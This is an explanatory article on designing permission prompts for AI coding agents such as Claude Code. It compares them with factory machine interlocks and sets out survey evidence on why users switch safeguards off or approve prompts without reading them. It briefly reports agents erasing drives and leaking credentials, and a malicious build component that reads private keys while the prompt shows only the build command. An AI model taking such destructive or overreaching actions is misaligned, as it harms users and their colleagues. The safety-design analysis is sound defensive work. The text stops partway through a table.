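# Designing permission gates for AI agents that users will not disable or bypass

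## What a permission gate is and how users bypass it

A permission gate is any check that an AI agent's action must pass before it takes effect. An AI agent is a large language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or send messages on someone's behalf. Agents sometimes make serious mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In some, the agent erased an entire drive or leaked login credentials to an attacker. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% described permanent loss.

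A permission gate is usually a prompt for the user to approve or deny an action by the agent. Many users get tired of these prompts and switch them off, change the settings so that they rarely appear, or approve them without looking. Designing a gate that people will leave in place and that still does some good is a problem older than AI, and makers of industrial machines have worked on their own version of it for decades.

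### A short coding session

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The model cannot act on the developer's computer directly. Instead, it produces a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next call. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds. The permission gate is part of the harness. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that Claude Code enforces the permission rules, and that what the user writes to the model only affects what the model attempts.

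The agent first reads the project's files, which needs no approval. Then it tries to change one. In Manual mode, where the user reviews actions one at a time, this triggers a permission prompt, a gate where a person approves or refuses a single action. The developer can approve only this edit, or approve file edits until the session ends.

Next the agent has to run the tests, which requires a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes. Shell commands can do nearly anything the developer could do at the keyboard. This prompt shows the command, `npm test`, with a short description ("Run the test suite") and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to a more automatic mode; no. The second answer creates an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Claude Code saves the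 rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session in the same project. Users can also write allow rules by hand, as broad as they like, along with ask rules that force a prompt and deny rules that block an action. When rules conflict, deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules.

Once the tests pass, the agent tries to push the change, or send it to the team's shared code repository. Another prompt appears in the same form as the one for the tests, although the stakes are now higher. The developer can undo a bad edit in seconds, but a push can give colleagues a broken program or expose a password, and that leak can't be undone.

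All this happened in Manual mode. A permission mode is a setting that decides which of an agent's actions bring up a prompt, which run and which the harness blocks. Anthropic's documentation describes six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What happens to an action that would need approval in Manual mode |
|---|---|
| Manual | A prompt appears |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands inside the project run; most other actions still bring up a prompt |
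| Plan | The agent researches and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit files until the user approves it |
| Auto | A second model reviews most such actions and lets them run or blocks them; ordinary edits inside the project run without review |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses the action unless the user has approved it in advance |
| Bypass permissions | The action runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home directory |

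Manual mode used to be the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in auto mode since August 2026, and in the current version they do so on every plan. In auto mode, the push in the example would normally go through without a prompt, as long as the reviewing model found no secrets or confidential data in it. A team that wants a person to see every push can add an ask rule, which triggers a prompt even in auto mode.

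Other products require approval for different actions. Three of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared asked before changing a file inside the project. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents, most of them for general office and web tasks, and found that they tended towards two extremes: frequent prompts, or decisions made by an automated reviewer (a model that judges actions in a person's place) with little transparency or user control.

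### The machine interlock

On a factory floor, a safeguard is a guard or protective device that keeps people from a machine's hazards. An interlock is a device that prevents the machine from running while its guard is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a switch senses whether the guard is closed, and the control system runs the dangerous parts only while the guard is closed. Opening the guard while those parts are moving triggers a stop.

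Permission prompts and machine interlocks both put a check between a worker and a task. Both hinder the worker whenever they operate, and people bypass both. DGUV's *New web portal* (2011), from the German accident insurers, reports that people bypass machine safeguards about a third of the time. NIOSH's *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), which the US workplace-safety institute commissioned from Boeing, describes a bottle-trimming machine whose clear doors shut it off when opened. A manager had the doors removed so that operators could reach jammed plastic bottles more easily. The machine later started up as a worker reached in to free one, injuring her hand.

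NIOSH defines an interlock as a device that keeps a system safe "without operator intervention", so it works just as well for a tired operator as for an alert one. A permission prompt, by contrast, protects only if someone reads it, understands it and is prepared to refuse. Even reading it may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command in a project where one third-party component is malicious. The command quietly reads the user's private keys, but the prompt shows only the build command.

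If a machine's interlock is intact, the machine is protected, and an inspector can see when a door is missing. A computer with every permission prompt switched on may still be unprotected, because users can approve prompts without reading them, and a list of approvals doesn't show which ones they read.

Some permission gates behave like interlocks. A deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode, whether or not anyone is paying attention. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, also works unattended, but it does not evaluate each action individually.

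### Four kinds of bypass

ISO uses the term "defeat" for any reasonably foreseeable act that makes an interlock inoperative or circumvents it. The equivalent for agents is bypass, which is any act by a user that makes a permission gate ineffective, even if the user doesn't intend that result. Agents that get past restrictions on their own are a separate problem, which is not covered here.

The most direct way to bypass a permission gate is to switch it off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026. Users do this to avoid constant prompts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that nobody can start a large task and walk away if every file change and shell command triggers a prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee,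 who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Some of that 25% is probably sensible configuration. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the computer. A developer who follows this advice relies on isolation instead of permission prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic does not say how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolated environments. The figure also counts sessions rather than users, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

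A user can instead leave the prompts on but approve so much in advance that they almost never appear. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Such a rule can be reasonable if, for example, it lets the agent run the test suite without asking and keeps the gate for everything else. But 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that execute code in languages such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, so permission to use one is close to permission to do anything, and Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent.

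The most natural reading is that all three percentages refer to active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If the 5% and 43% are shares of the rule-writers only, about a quarter of active users wrote broad rules. Either way, many users wrote them, and some may not have realised how much they were allowing, because a rule for Python, for example, looks narrow.

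Claude Code's auto mode suggests a rough line between configuration and bypass. It sets aside blanket rules and interpreter rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewing model, but keeps narrow ones such as the rule for `npm test`. By that standard, the 5% and the 43% are real bypass, at least outside a sandbox, while the 49.5% includes any sensible narrow rules people had written.

Anthropic's largest figure, that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, is the least informative. It includes both people who turned off every check and people who once told the agent to stop asking before running tests, an option the prompt offers. Anthropic published all these numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to present them as evidence of failure. The counts look credible, but it is less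 clear how much bypassing they show.

Both of these kinds of bypass are easy to count because a mode or a rule leaves a record. Approving requests without reading them is harder to detect, since the log shows the same approval whether or not the user read the request. A high approval rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports, doesn't show how often this happens, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

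In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% did so often for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are all self-reported, and people are more likely to overstate their care than to understate it.

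In the last kind of bypass, the user leaves the gate in place and performs the action outside it. For instance, Anthropic's automated reviewer will never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, but the user can still run the refused command themselves. Whether that is bypass depends on the user's reasons. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed preferred to delete files or change system settings themselves because they did not trust the agent to do it, which is caution. But a user who runs a refused command only to get around the refusal defeats the purpose of the gate.

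An employee can also take a whole task this way, turning to a service the employer does not control if the approved agent is too restrictive. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's governance. The figure covers all AI use, and many of those workers lacked adequate tools or training from their employer, so it is better evidence that this route is available and widely used than evidence about agents or their gates.

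### Four views of the remedy

Machine-safety specialists tend to think that people bypass a safeguard because doing so helps them with their work, and that designers should remove that benefit. Another view, from research on office security, is that people will put only limited effort into following security rules, so gates should require less of it. A stricter view is that organisations should lock the gates and forbid bypass, for example through managed settings that users cannot change. The newest view, and the one behind auto mode, is that software should handle routine approvals and leave the exceptions to people.

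Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: whether people stop dangerous actions when prompted to decide, and whether fewer or better prompts would restore their attention.

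## The view that people bypass safeguards because it helps their work

Machine-safety specialists use the term "incentive to bypass" for the benefit a user gains in a given task by working without a safeguard. Many of them argue that as long as this incentive remains, warnings and stronger locks will mostly change how people bypass the safeguard, so the machine has to be designed so that people can do the job with the safeguard working.

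The fullest evidence for this view comes from Germany, where accident insurers also inspect factories. By the early 2000s, inspectors were reporting more and more severe injuries on machines with disabled safeguards, but the accident statistics did not record bypass, so nobody knew how common it was. HVBG, then the insurers' federation and a forerunner of DGUV, had a team of engineers, psychologists and other specialists investigate. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, report the team's findings from two questionnaires.

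### 940 estimates and 202 machines

In the short questionnaire, 940 people gave general estimates. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other company staff on the insurers' training courses. On average, they estimated that 14.1% of machine safeguards were permanently bypassed and another 22.7% temporarily, or about 37% in total.

The 37% is best read as a rough consensus of opinion among people who know factories well, and their estimates varied a lot. For permanent bypass, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the total at about 32%, and the visiting inspectors put it at 38%. The head of workplace safety at an Audi plant told the team that bypass probably happened there too, but that he couldn't confirm anything like these frequencies.

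Inspectors filled in the long questionnaire for 202 actual machines, either when they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit or when staff openly told them about one. The questions covered how and why people had bypassed the safeguard, what the operator thought of the danger and what the company did about it.

This sample provides much more information about causes, but it overrepresents bypasses that an inspector can see, such as a spare part stuck in a door switch, compared with changes to a machine's software. A more serious problem for the argument is that it includes only bypassed machines, so Apfeld and colleagues could not test whether the bypassed safeguards interfered with work more than intact ones did.

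### What operators gained

Most of the bypasses were simple. A common type of door switch has a socket on the machine's frame and a metal tongue on the door. When the door closes, the tongue slides into the socket and the machine can run. An operator can unscrew the tongue or get a spare and leave it in the socket, so that the machine can run with the door open. Switch manufacturers admitted privately that they sold far more tongues than switches. Of the 126 bypass descriptions the team collected, 92 involved a mechanical door switch of this or a similar type, and only four involved software.

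Bypassing the safeguard took 12 minutes on average, according to the 97 people who answered that question. For 74% of the machines, respondents said that disabling the safeguard took no great effort. About 90% of the bypasses were also quick to undo, so the safeguard could be restored before an inspection. Of the machines with a known date, 58% were built in 1995 or later, so old equipment does not explain the bypasses.

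In return for those 12 minutes, about a quarter of the operators said they worked faster or produced more, and a similar share said they could see the work better. 9% said the job required the bypass. The 940 people who answered the short questionnaire gave similar explanations. Of the reasons they gave, 43% concerned time or output, and only 11% concerned not knowing about the danger or underestimating it.

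Bypassing a safeguard could save a lot of time. Respondents estimated that clearing a fault took 59% longer on average with the safeguard working, although only 68 people answered and a few very high estimates pulled the average up. At that rate, a fault that takes 10 minutes to clear with the safeguard bypassed would take about 16 with it working, and by about the second fault the bypass would have saved as much time as it took to set up.

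Some jobs cannot be done with the safeguards active. One company used a computer-controlled machining centre, built in 2001 to the relevant European standard, to finish large one-off moulds. The machine had two operating modes, each with its own safeguards. Automatic mode, used for production, required a closed door, and setup mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute. To find the starting point for a cut, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand into a recess that was hard to see through the window. The cutter also had to spin at 5,000 revolutions per minute or more, or it would break when it touched the metal. Neither mode let the operator see the recess clearly while the cutter spun that fast, so the company bypassed the door switch by leaving a tongue in it permanently.

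The share of bypassed machines that had no safe way to do the task is unclear. Apfeld and colleagues' overview puts it at 30 to 40% for machines bypassed for automatic running or setup, but their engineering chapter gives much higher figures of 60 out of 100 for automatic running and 63 out of 82 for other work. The lower range seems to come from subtracting one total from another. Respondents named automatic running 100 times as a purpose of the bypass and 70 times as a mode with a safe method, which leaves 30. But some of those 70 machines may have been bypassed only for other tasks, in which case 30 is too low. Even 30% would mean that many machines could not be used as intended without breaking the rules.

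Machines that offered a safe method are a harder test for this view, because operators bypassed their safeguards anyway. Of the machines bypassed for automatic running, 40 were of this kind. Respondents complained that the safeguard blocked the view on five of the eight machining centres in this group, and that it slowed the work on seven of the 12 computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. These complaints fit the idea that operators had an incentive to bypass the safeguards, but the numbers are tiny. Apfeld and colleagues doubted the complaint about the view, because coolant and flying metal chips hide the workpiece in a machining centre even when the door is open.

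Respondents found the safeguards only a moderate nuisance on average, and some were no nuisance at all. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much), the average rating was 2.6 for how far the safeguard restricted the view and 2.01 for how far it slowed the work. A moderate nuisance may be enough to make people bypass a safeguard when doing so takes 12 minutes and nobody objects, but then low effort and tolerance help explain the bypassing, along with the benefit to the work.

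Apfeld and colleagues nevertheless argue that bypass will stop only when safeguards no longer hinder the work, and that other measures can at best supplement this. They have good evidence that hindrance is a major cause, but not that removing it is the only thing that works, since they never compared machines before and after such a change.

### Why bypass comes to feel safe

The psychologists on the team explained the behaviour through reinforcement, which is any consequence of an act that makes a person more likely to repeat it. Bypass adds something welcome (positive reinforcement), because the operator finishes sooner and sees more, and it removes something unwelcome (negative reinforcement), because the interruptions stop. Punishment would make bypass less likely, but it rarely comes. In about 60% of the questionnaires on bypassed machines, respondents said that the company tolerated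 bypass.

By contrast, an operator who leaves the guard in place is inconvenienced every day, and nobody notices the benefit because it is an accident that doesn't happen.

On this account, each time an operator reaches into a bypassed machine and comes out unhurt, the act seems a little safer. After a thousand times, the operator assumes that nothing will ever happen and stops weighing the risk. Most operators don't believe they are taking much of a risk, so on this account they are not being reckless.

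Several findings fit this view. Almost 90% of operators knew that their machine was bypassed, but only 7% felt unsafe using it, and only 3% saw bypass as a sporting challenge. In 69% of cases, a bypass made for a particular task stayed in place when the machine went back to automatic running. Some of these machines may have been bypassed for automatic running originally, so the true share of forgotten or abandoned bypasses could be lower. One finding fits less well: 29% agreed that they were brave and gladly accepted the higher risk, which suggests that some people knowingly took the risk.

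On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger of bypassing safeguards at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. In 121 of 178 cases, the operator's rating was lower than the expert's rating of the same machine.

However, many of these "operator" ratings may be an inspector's guess at what the operator thought. An inspector filled in the operator's section in 96 of the 202 questionnaires, and the operator took part in only 22 of those. The average was not significantly different when company staff took part, which is some reassurance. But the experts' own ratings were lower when staff took part (3.94) than when they didn't (4.5), so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

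Even a real gap would not prove that experience had dulled the operators' sense of danger. People who already see little danger may be more likely to bypass, and operators have an obvious reason to play down the danger when talking to an inspector. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same operators over time.

The point about rare harm is easier to accept. Inspectors recorded accidents on 27 of the 202 machines and near accidents on 13, though the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them. That is a bad record, but an individual operator can still go years without seeing anyone hurt. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings*, a British trade-press report, describes an experienced machinist who almost lost a finger when his hand slipped into the cutter of a milling machine while he was clearing metal chips with a stick. The door's interlock had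 been out of action for at least two years.

### The 2020 to 2022 survey and the role of managers

IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, returned to the subject between 2020 and 2022 with a five-minute questionnaire. It promoted the questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, and most of the 839 respondents were safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), respondents estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines. Like the 37%, this is an average of opinions, and people who already cared about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

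The answers about tasks again suggest that people have an incentive to bypass safeguards. 63.3% of respondents said people most often do so when finding and clearing faults, 52.1% said during setup and adjustment, and 51.1% said during repair. In all of these tasks, a person needs to see the machine move or control it precisely, which a closed guard makes difficult.

People also seem to bypass devices less when the devices obstruct them less. While 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently bypassed movable guards, only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone gets too close but otherwise don't get in the way. Light barriers may also be harder to bypass, though, so the difference doesn't show whether people had less reason to bypass them or found it too much effort.

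The drop from 37% to 27.2% looks like progress, and 57.3% of respondents did think that bypass had become less common over the previous decade. But the two surveys measured different things:

| | 2004 survey (Apfeld and colleagues) | 2020 to 2022 survey (DGUV) |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Industries | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Bypassed permanently | 14.1% | 10.0% |
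| Bypassed temporarily | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | About 37% | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal firms only | Not asked | 39.6% |

The share of safeguards that are bypassed can differ from the share of machines with at least one bypassed safeguard, because a machine can have several safeguards. If ten machines have three safeguards each, and operators have bypassed one safeguard on each of four machines, then 13% of the safeguards are bypassed but 40% of the machines are affected. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a press statement on DGUV's website reports the 2006 result as 37% of machines.

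The mix of industries matters even more. In the later survey, the estimate was 22.4% for chemical firms and 39.6% for wood and metal firms, and the wood and metal firms are the closest match to those in the earlier study. Because of the difference between machines and safeguards, a decline is still possible even with the 39.6% estimate, but the figures cannot show one.

In the later survey, just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass in their company or one they supervised. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were bypassed in companies where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. In companies where managers tolerated bypass, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% in the others. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, reports that the link with tolerance was statistically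 significant. It quotes IFA's Stefan Otto as saying that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that people can't tamper with.

This correlation doesn't establish that tolerance causes bypassing. The survey question was whether a superior had known about a bypass, and DGUV treats knowing as tolerating. But managers have more chances to find out about a bypass in a company with more bypassed machines, so frequent bypassing could produce the "tolerance". Company size could also explain part of the link. Firms with fewer than 50 employees had a higher estimated share of bypassed machines than large firms (37.1% compared with 23.1%), and their managers were more likely to know. Small firms also gave the problem less attention when they bought machines, so their operators may have had worse machines as well as more lenient managers.

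Still, managers probably have some influence. In the 2006 study, respondents said in 83% of the answers to the operators' questions that the bypass benefited the company, and in 14% of the questionnaires that the company expected operators to bypass. Apfeld and colleagues also found 19 cases in which the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguard, and ten machines that came with the means to do it, such as a key or a code. Often everyone in the workplace shares the incentive to bypass, including the people who are supposed to object. The stricter view of the remedy depends on a separate question, which is how much managers can achieve with sanctions and locks.

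### British machine shops

A small study for HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, reached similar conclusions by talking to people in workshops about computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal by following a program. HSE's summary, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, reports that operatives, supervisors and managers all regarded bypassing interlocks as normal. They associated it with setting up the machine, testing new programs, removing metal chips and smoothing rough edges. HSE warns that the findings may not apply to the whole industry.

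The researchers sorted the causes into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing influences. These terms are also used in health promotion, where predisposing influences are the knowledge and beliefs a person brings to an act, enabling influences make the act possible, and reinforcing influences are consequences that encourage the person to repeat it. The scheme is useful because it allows for causes other than the incentive. To bypass a safeguard, a person needs the ability as well as a reason.

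In *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, Jeremy Procter, who runs a company that makes machine guards, describes the findings in more detail. Operatives complained that they couldn't see the work properly, especially once metal chips had scratched the clear panels, and that large or awkward workpieces didn't fit behind the guard. Some said they got more done if they could clear chips without stopping the machine. These are reinforcing influences, and so is a supervisor who ignores the bypassing. Older machines had switches that were easy to fool, which enabled the bypassing.

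The main predisposing influence was confidence. The British operatives generally knew the hazards, but many believed their experience let them work safely without guards, for instance by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. Some thought warning signs were only useful for apprentices. They differed slightly from the German operators, who had stopped thinking about the risk. More information about the danger would probably do little for the British operatives, because they had already considered it and trusted themselves to manage it.

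Procter concludes that designers should provide guards that protect people without hindering production. His company sells guards, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the complaints he reports closely match those of the German operators.

### What carries over to the users of AI agents

The incentive to bypass safeguards also applies to AI agents. A developer who wants to leave a long task running cannot do so with manual approval, much as neither of the machining centre's two modes allowed the job to be done.

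Safeguards are also much easier to bypass on an agent. The machine operators needed about 12 minutes and sometimes a screwdriver, while an agent's user only has to click once or change a setting. Only ten of the 202 German machines came with a way to bypass the safeguards, but coding agents such as Claude Code have one built in. As with the machines, a bypass may also outlast its purpose, because a saved allow rule stays in force until the user remembers to remove it.

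Bypassing safeguards probably comes to feel safe to agent users too, since most of the actions they approve are harmless. Their experience may mislead them even more than an operator's does. An operator who gets hurt knows at once, but an agent can leak a password without the user ever finding out, so a long run without visible trouble is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

The role of managers applies only partly to AI agents. A company can tolerate or discourage employees bypassing permission gates, but many people use agents on their own, with no manager to notice.

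One of the main reasons operators bypass machine guards is to see what the machine is doing. This reason does not apply to permission prompts, which show the user what the agent is about to do, so a user who switches them off usually sees less. Agent users bypass prompts mostly to save time and attention, and a gate that gave them a better view would not remove that reason.

The most important difference between machine operators and agent users is who gets hurt. Operators risk their own bodies, and many of them bypass safeguards anyway. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, a warning from the South Australian regulator, describes a worker who became trapped in a CNC machine and broke several ribs after someone had overridden the door's interlock with a home-made metal key. Agent users risk files, money and credentials, and part of the damage may fall on colleagues or customers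 who had no say. Because agent users have less to fear for themselves, they have less reason to put up with a gate that gets in their way. Bypassing it is sometimes reasonable, as when a developer runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project.

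## How machine standards remove the reason to bypass

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for machine interlocks, designers first look for reasons an operator would want to bypass the interlock and remove the ones they can. They have to make bypassing harder only if a reason remains. Earlier rules concentrated on making it harder, and EU law is still worded that way.

### From tamper-resistant switches to motives

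Until January 2027, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) governs the design of machines sold in the EU, and it prohibits guards that are easy to bypass. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) explains that if an operator can disable a safeguard with readily available tools, the machine may not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The same clause of the directive limits how far a guard may block the view of the work, which addresses one common motive for bypass, but the directive gives designers no method for finding the others.

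Manufacturers look to standards for that kind of detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognised it, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standard for interlocks was EN 1088, and ISO 14119 was its international counterpart from 1998.

In 2007 ISO rewrote the passage on bypass and attributed the problem primarily to "shortcomings in the design of the machine". Designers could now avoid the usual requirements for tamper-resistant switches in two ways. They could have the control system guard against bypass, for example by testing the switch regularly, or they could remove the foreseeable reason for it, for example by providing operating modes in which people could do every foreseeable task safely and efficiently. ISO noted that removing the reason could prevent bypass altogether. But designers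 were not required to do so, and most of the new text was still about rivets, one-way screws and hidden switches.

The 2013 edition made the search for motives part of the required procedure. Control Engineering's *Machine Safety* describes that edition as an update that also absorbed EN 1088. The headings changed more slowly, from "Design to minimize defeat possibilities" in 2007 to "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices" by the ISO draft of 2021. The scope statement in ISO's final draft of 2024 still mentions only the possibility of defeat.

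ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, also requires designers to consider whether a safeguard slows the work or is hard to use or maintain, because each of these gives people a reason to bypass it (Haghighi, *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, doctoral thesis, 2020). The standard puts safe design before safeguards. DGUV's guide for manufacturers, *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), notes that if the design has already reduced the risk, the machine may need no further safeguard, which leaves almost nothing to bypass.

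The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the new regulation also covers software, cybersecurity and AI. The regulation still requires that guards not be easy to bypass, and the method for finding motives to bypass them remains in the standards.

### The order of the steps

Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a summary by a manufacturer of interlocks, divides the procedure into four steps.

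Designers start with basic measures, such as choosing a suitable switch and fastening it properly. Some switches react to any piece of metal nearby, so an operator can bypass them with any metal scrap. Designers may use these switches only where they can reasonably expect that nobody will try to bypass them.

The designer next asks whether anyone would foreseeably want to bypass the interlock. If not, the basic measures are enough and the procedure ends.

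If users have a motive to bypass a safeguard, the designer tries to remove or reduce that motive, either by changing the machine or by adding an operating mode for a task such as setup, tool changing or fault finding. At the German mould-making company, neither of the machining centre's two modes let the operator see into a recess while the cutter spun at the necessary speed. A designer might have fitted a camera that showed the recess, or added a mode that allowed that speed with the door open under tight restrictions.

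Additional measures come last, and only if a motive to bypass remains. The designer can put the switch where nobody can reach it with the door open, or weld the metal tongue to the door so that nobody can unscrew it. The designer can also use a coded switch, which responds only to a matching part. In ISO's 2024 draft, a low-level code has at most nine variations and a high-level code has more than 1,000, so with a high-level code, a spare tongue or tag from another machine would almost never work. The control system can also check for signals that never change. If somebody must open the door to load the machine, but the door switch has signaled "closed" all week, the switch probably has a spare tongue in it.

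Additional measures make bypassing harder but do not reduce its benefit. Fortress Safety argues that the problem "just moves elsewhere" if designers concentrate on these measures, and it criticised the drafters of the current edition for doing so. This criticism is not obviously self-serving, since the company sells interlocks and would presumably profit from stricter requirements for them.

DGUV's guide says designers should make bypassing harder from the beginning, rather than leave the additional measures until last, because people may bypass a safeguard even with little incentive if doing so takes little time or material. This fits the German machines, whose safeguards were often only a moderate nuisance. Bypassing an agent's permission gate takes a click instead of 12 minutes, so an even weaker incentive may be enough. A designer who relies on removing the incentive will therefore have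 to remove nearly all of it.

### Rating the incentive

The second step depends on someone judging correctly whether an incentive exists. IFA, the German insurers' research institute, developed a worksheet for this, and ISO 14119 includes it as guidance. IFA's *MaSeM* describes the current version, a free web app. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) gives the full instructions.

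For each safeguard, the assessor lists every task people do in the area it protects, including rare ones such as cleaning and repair, and the operating mode for each task. Someone who knows how to operate the machine then answers whether that mode permits the task and whether a person can do the task without bypassing the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive to bypass it is high, and the assessor doesn't need to ask about the benefits of doing so.

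If both answers are yes, the operator imagines that the safeguard is not there and rates how much each aspect of the work would improve: 0 for no benefit, + for a slight one and ++ for a clear one. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, lists 11 possible benefits in English:

- easier or more convenient work
- faster work or higher output
- greater machine capacity
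- greater precision
- better visibility
- better audibility
- less physical effort
- less travel
- greater freedom of movement
- better flow of material
- fewer interruptions

The ratings lead to one of three results for each task:

| Incentive | When it applies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every benefit is 0 | The design needs no change; if people bypass the safeguard anyway, the cause lies elsewhere |
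| Present | At least one benefit is + or ++ | The safeguard hinders the work, and the designer should look for improvements |
| High | The mode does not permit the task, or the task is impossible without bypass | The machine is unsafe and has to change |

DGUV requires assessors to give the whole safeguard its worst result on any task, rather than an average, because people often leave a bypass in place after the task that prompted it. For example, a guard might cause no trouble in nine everyday tasks but make a yearly adjustment impossible. Its average would look good, but an operator who removes the guard for the adjustment may never put it back.

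The middle result, "present", is vague because it covers both a safeguard that delays the operator by a second and one that delays them by an hour. DGUV acknowledges that the method cannot predict whether people will bypass either one, since that also depends on the company's culture and on how much a person will tolerate. Tomei suggests scoring each benefit and considering the total as well, which would separate slight incentives from strong ones. But someone would then have to decide what total is acceptable, and the method includes no data for setting that limit.

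DGUV also states that the likelihood of bypass is directly proportional to the benefit of bypassing, and cites the 2006 study of German machines. That study included only bypassed machines, so it cannot support such an exact claim.

### What field tests have found

Haghighi found no sign that anyone had tested or validated IFA's worksheet. She and her two supervisors developed a longer version for machines already in use. It covers 72 possible incentives to bypass, including some unrelated to the machine, such as stress, habits and managers who ignore bypassing. It rates the probability of bypass on four levels, from low to high.

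*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports a trial of this version in four Quebec plants. Five safety practitioners used it to assess 37 activities on 18 machines and found that workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. The most frequent incentives to bypass safeguards mostly concerned productivity. Practitioners commented that incentives could differ enormously between activities, which supports IFA's decision to assess each task separately.

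The trial's main result was a satisfaction score of 82%, the average share of "yes" answers in the companies' questionnaires about the tool. The score shows that practitioners found the tool useful, but it doesn't measure whether the tool's ratings are accurate. The ratings also partly repeat what the practitioners already knew, because the tool set all the incentives to zero and returned a low probability of bypass if they reported that workers could not bypass a safeguard during an activity. A fairer test would have practitioners rate machines without knowing which ones people bypass. Researchers would have to return after the plants had acted on the results to find out whether the method reduces bypass.

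The evidence for the rules as a whole is no better. DGUV writes that manufacturers and operating companies now have a duty to prevent incentives to bypass safeguards, but that accidents involving bypassed safeguards keep happening. Half of the bypassed machines in the 2006 study had a CE mark, so formal compliance did not rule out bypassing. New rules also take a long time to reach the factory floor, because a company may keep a machine for 20 or 30 years. An agent's developer can change a permission gate with a software update and see within weeks whether users still bypass it, so the view would be much easier to test on agents than on machines.

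### A coding agent with five tasks

ISO and IFA wrote their procedures for machines, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The example below assesses one safeguard, the permission prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode, for a developer who has written no allow rules. The ratings are illustrative judgements. A real assessment would ask developers who use the agent every day.

The five tasks are reading files, running tests, installing a package (ready-made code published by others), deleting a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and deploying (releasing the new version to users). The developer sometimes works alongside the agent and sometimes gives it a long job and leaves, and the incentive differs between the two.

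| Task | Benefits of bypass with the developer present | Incentive, developer present | Incentive, developer away | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | None, because no prompt appears | Low | Low | No change to the prompt; keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach |
| Running tests | Speed ++, fewer interruptions ++ | Present | High | Run tests in a sandbox without a prompt |
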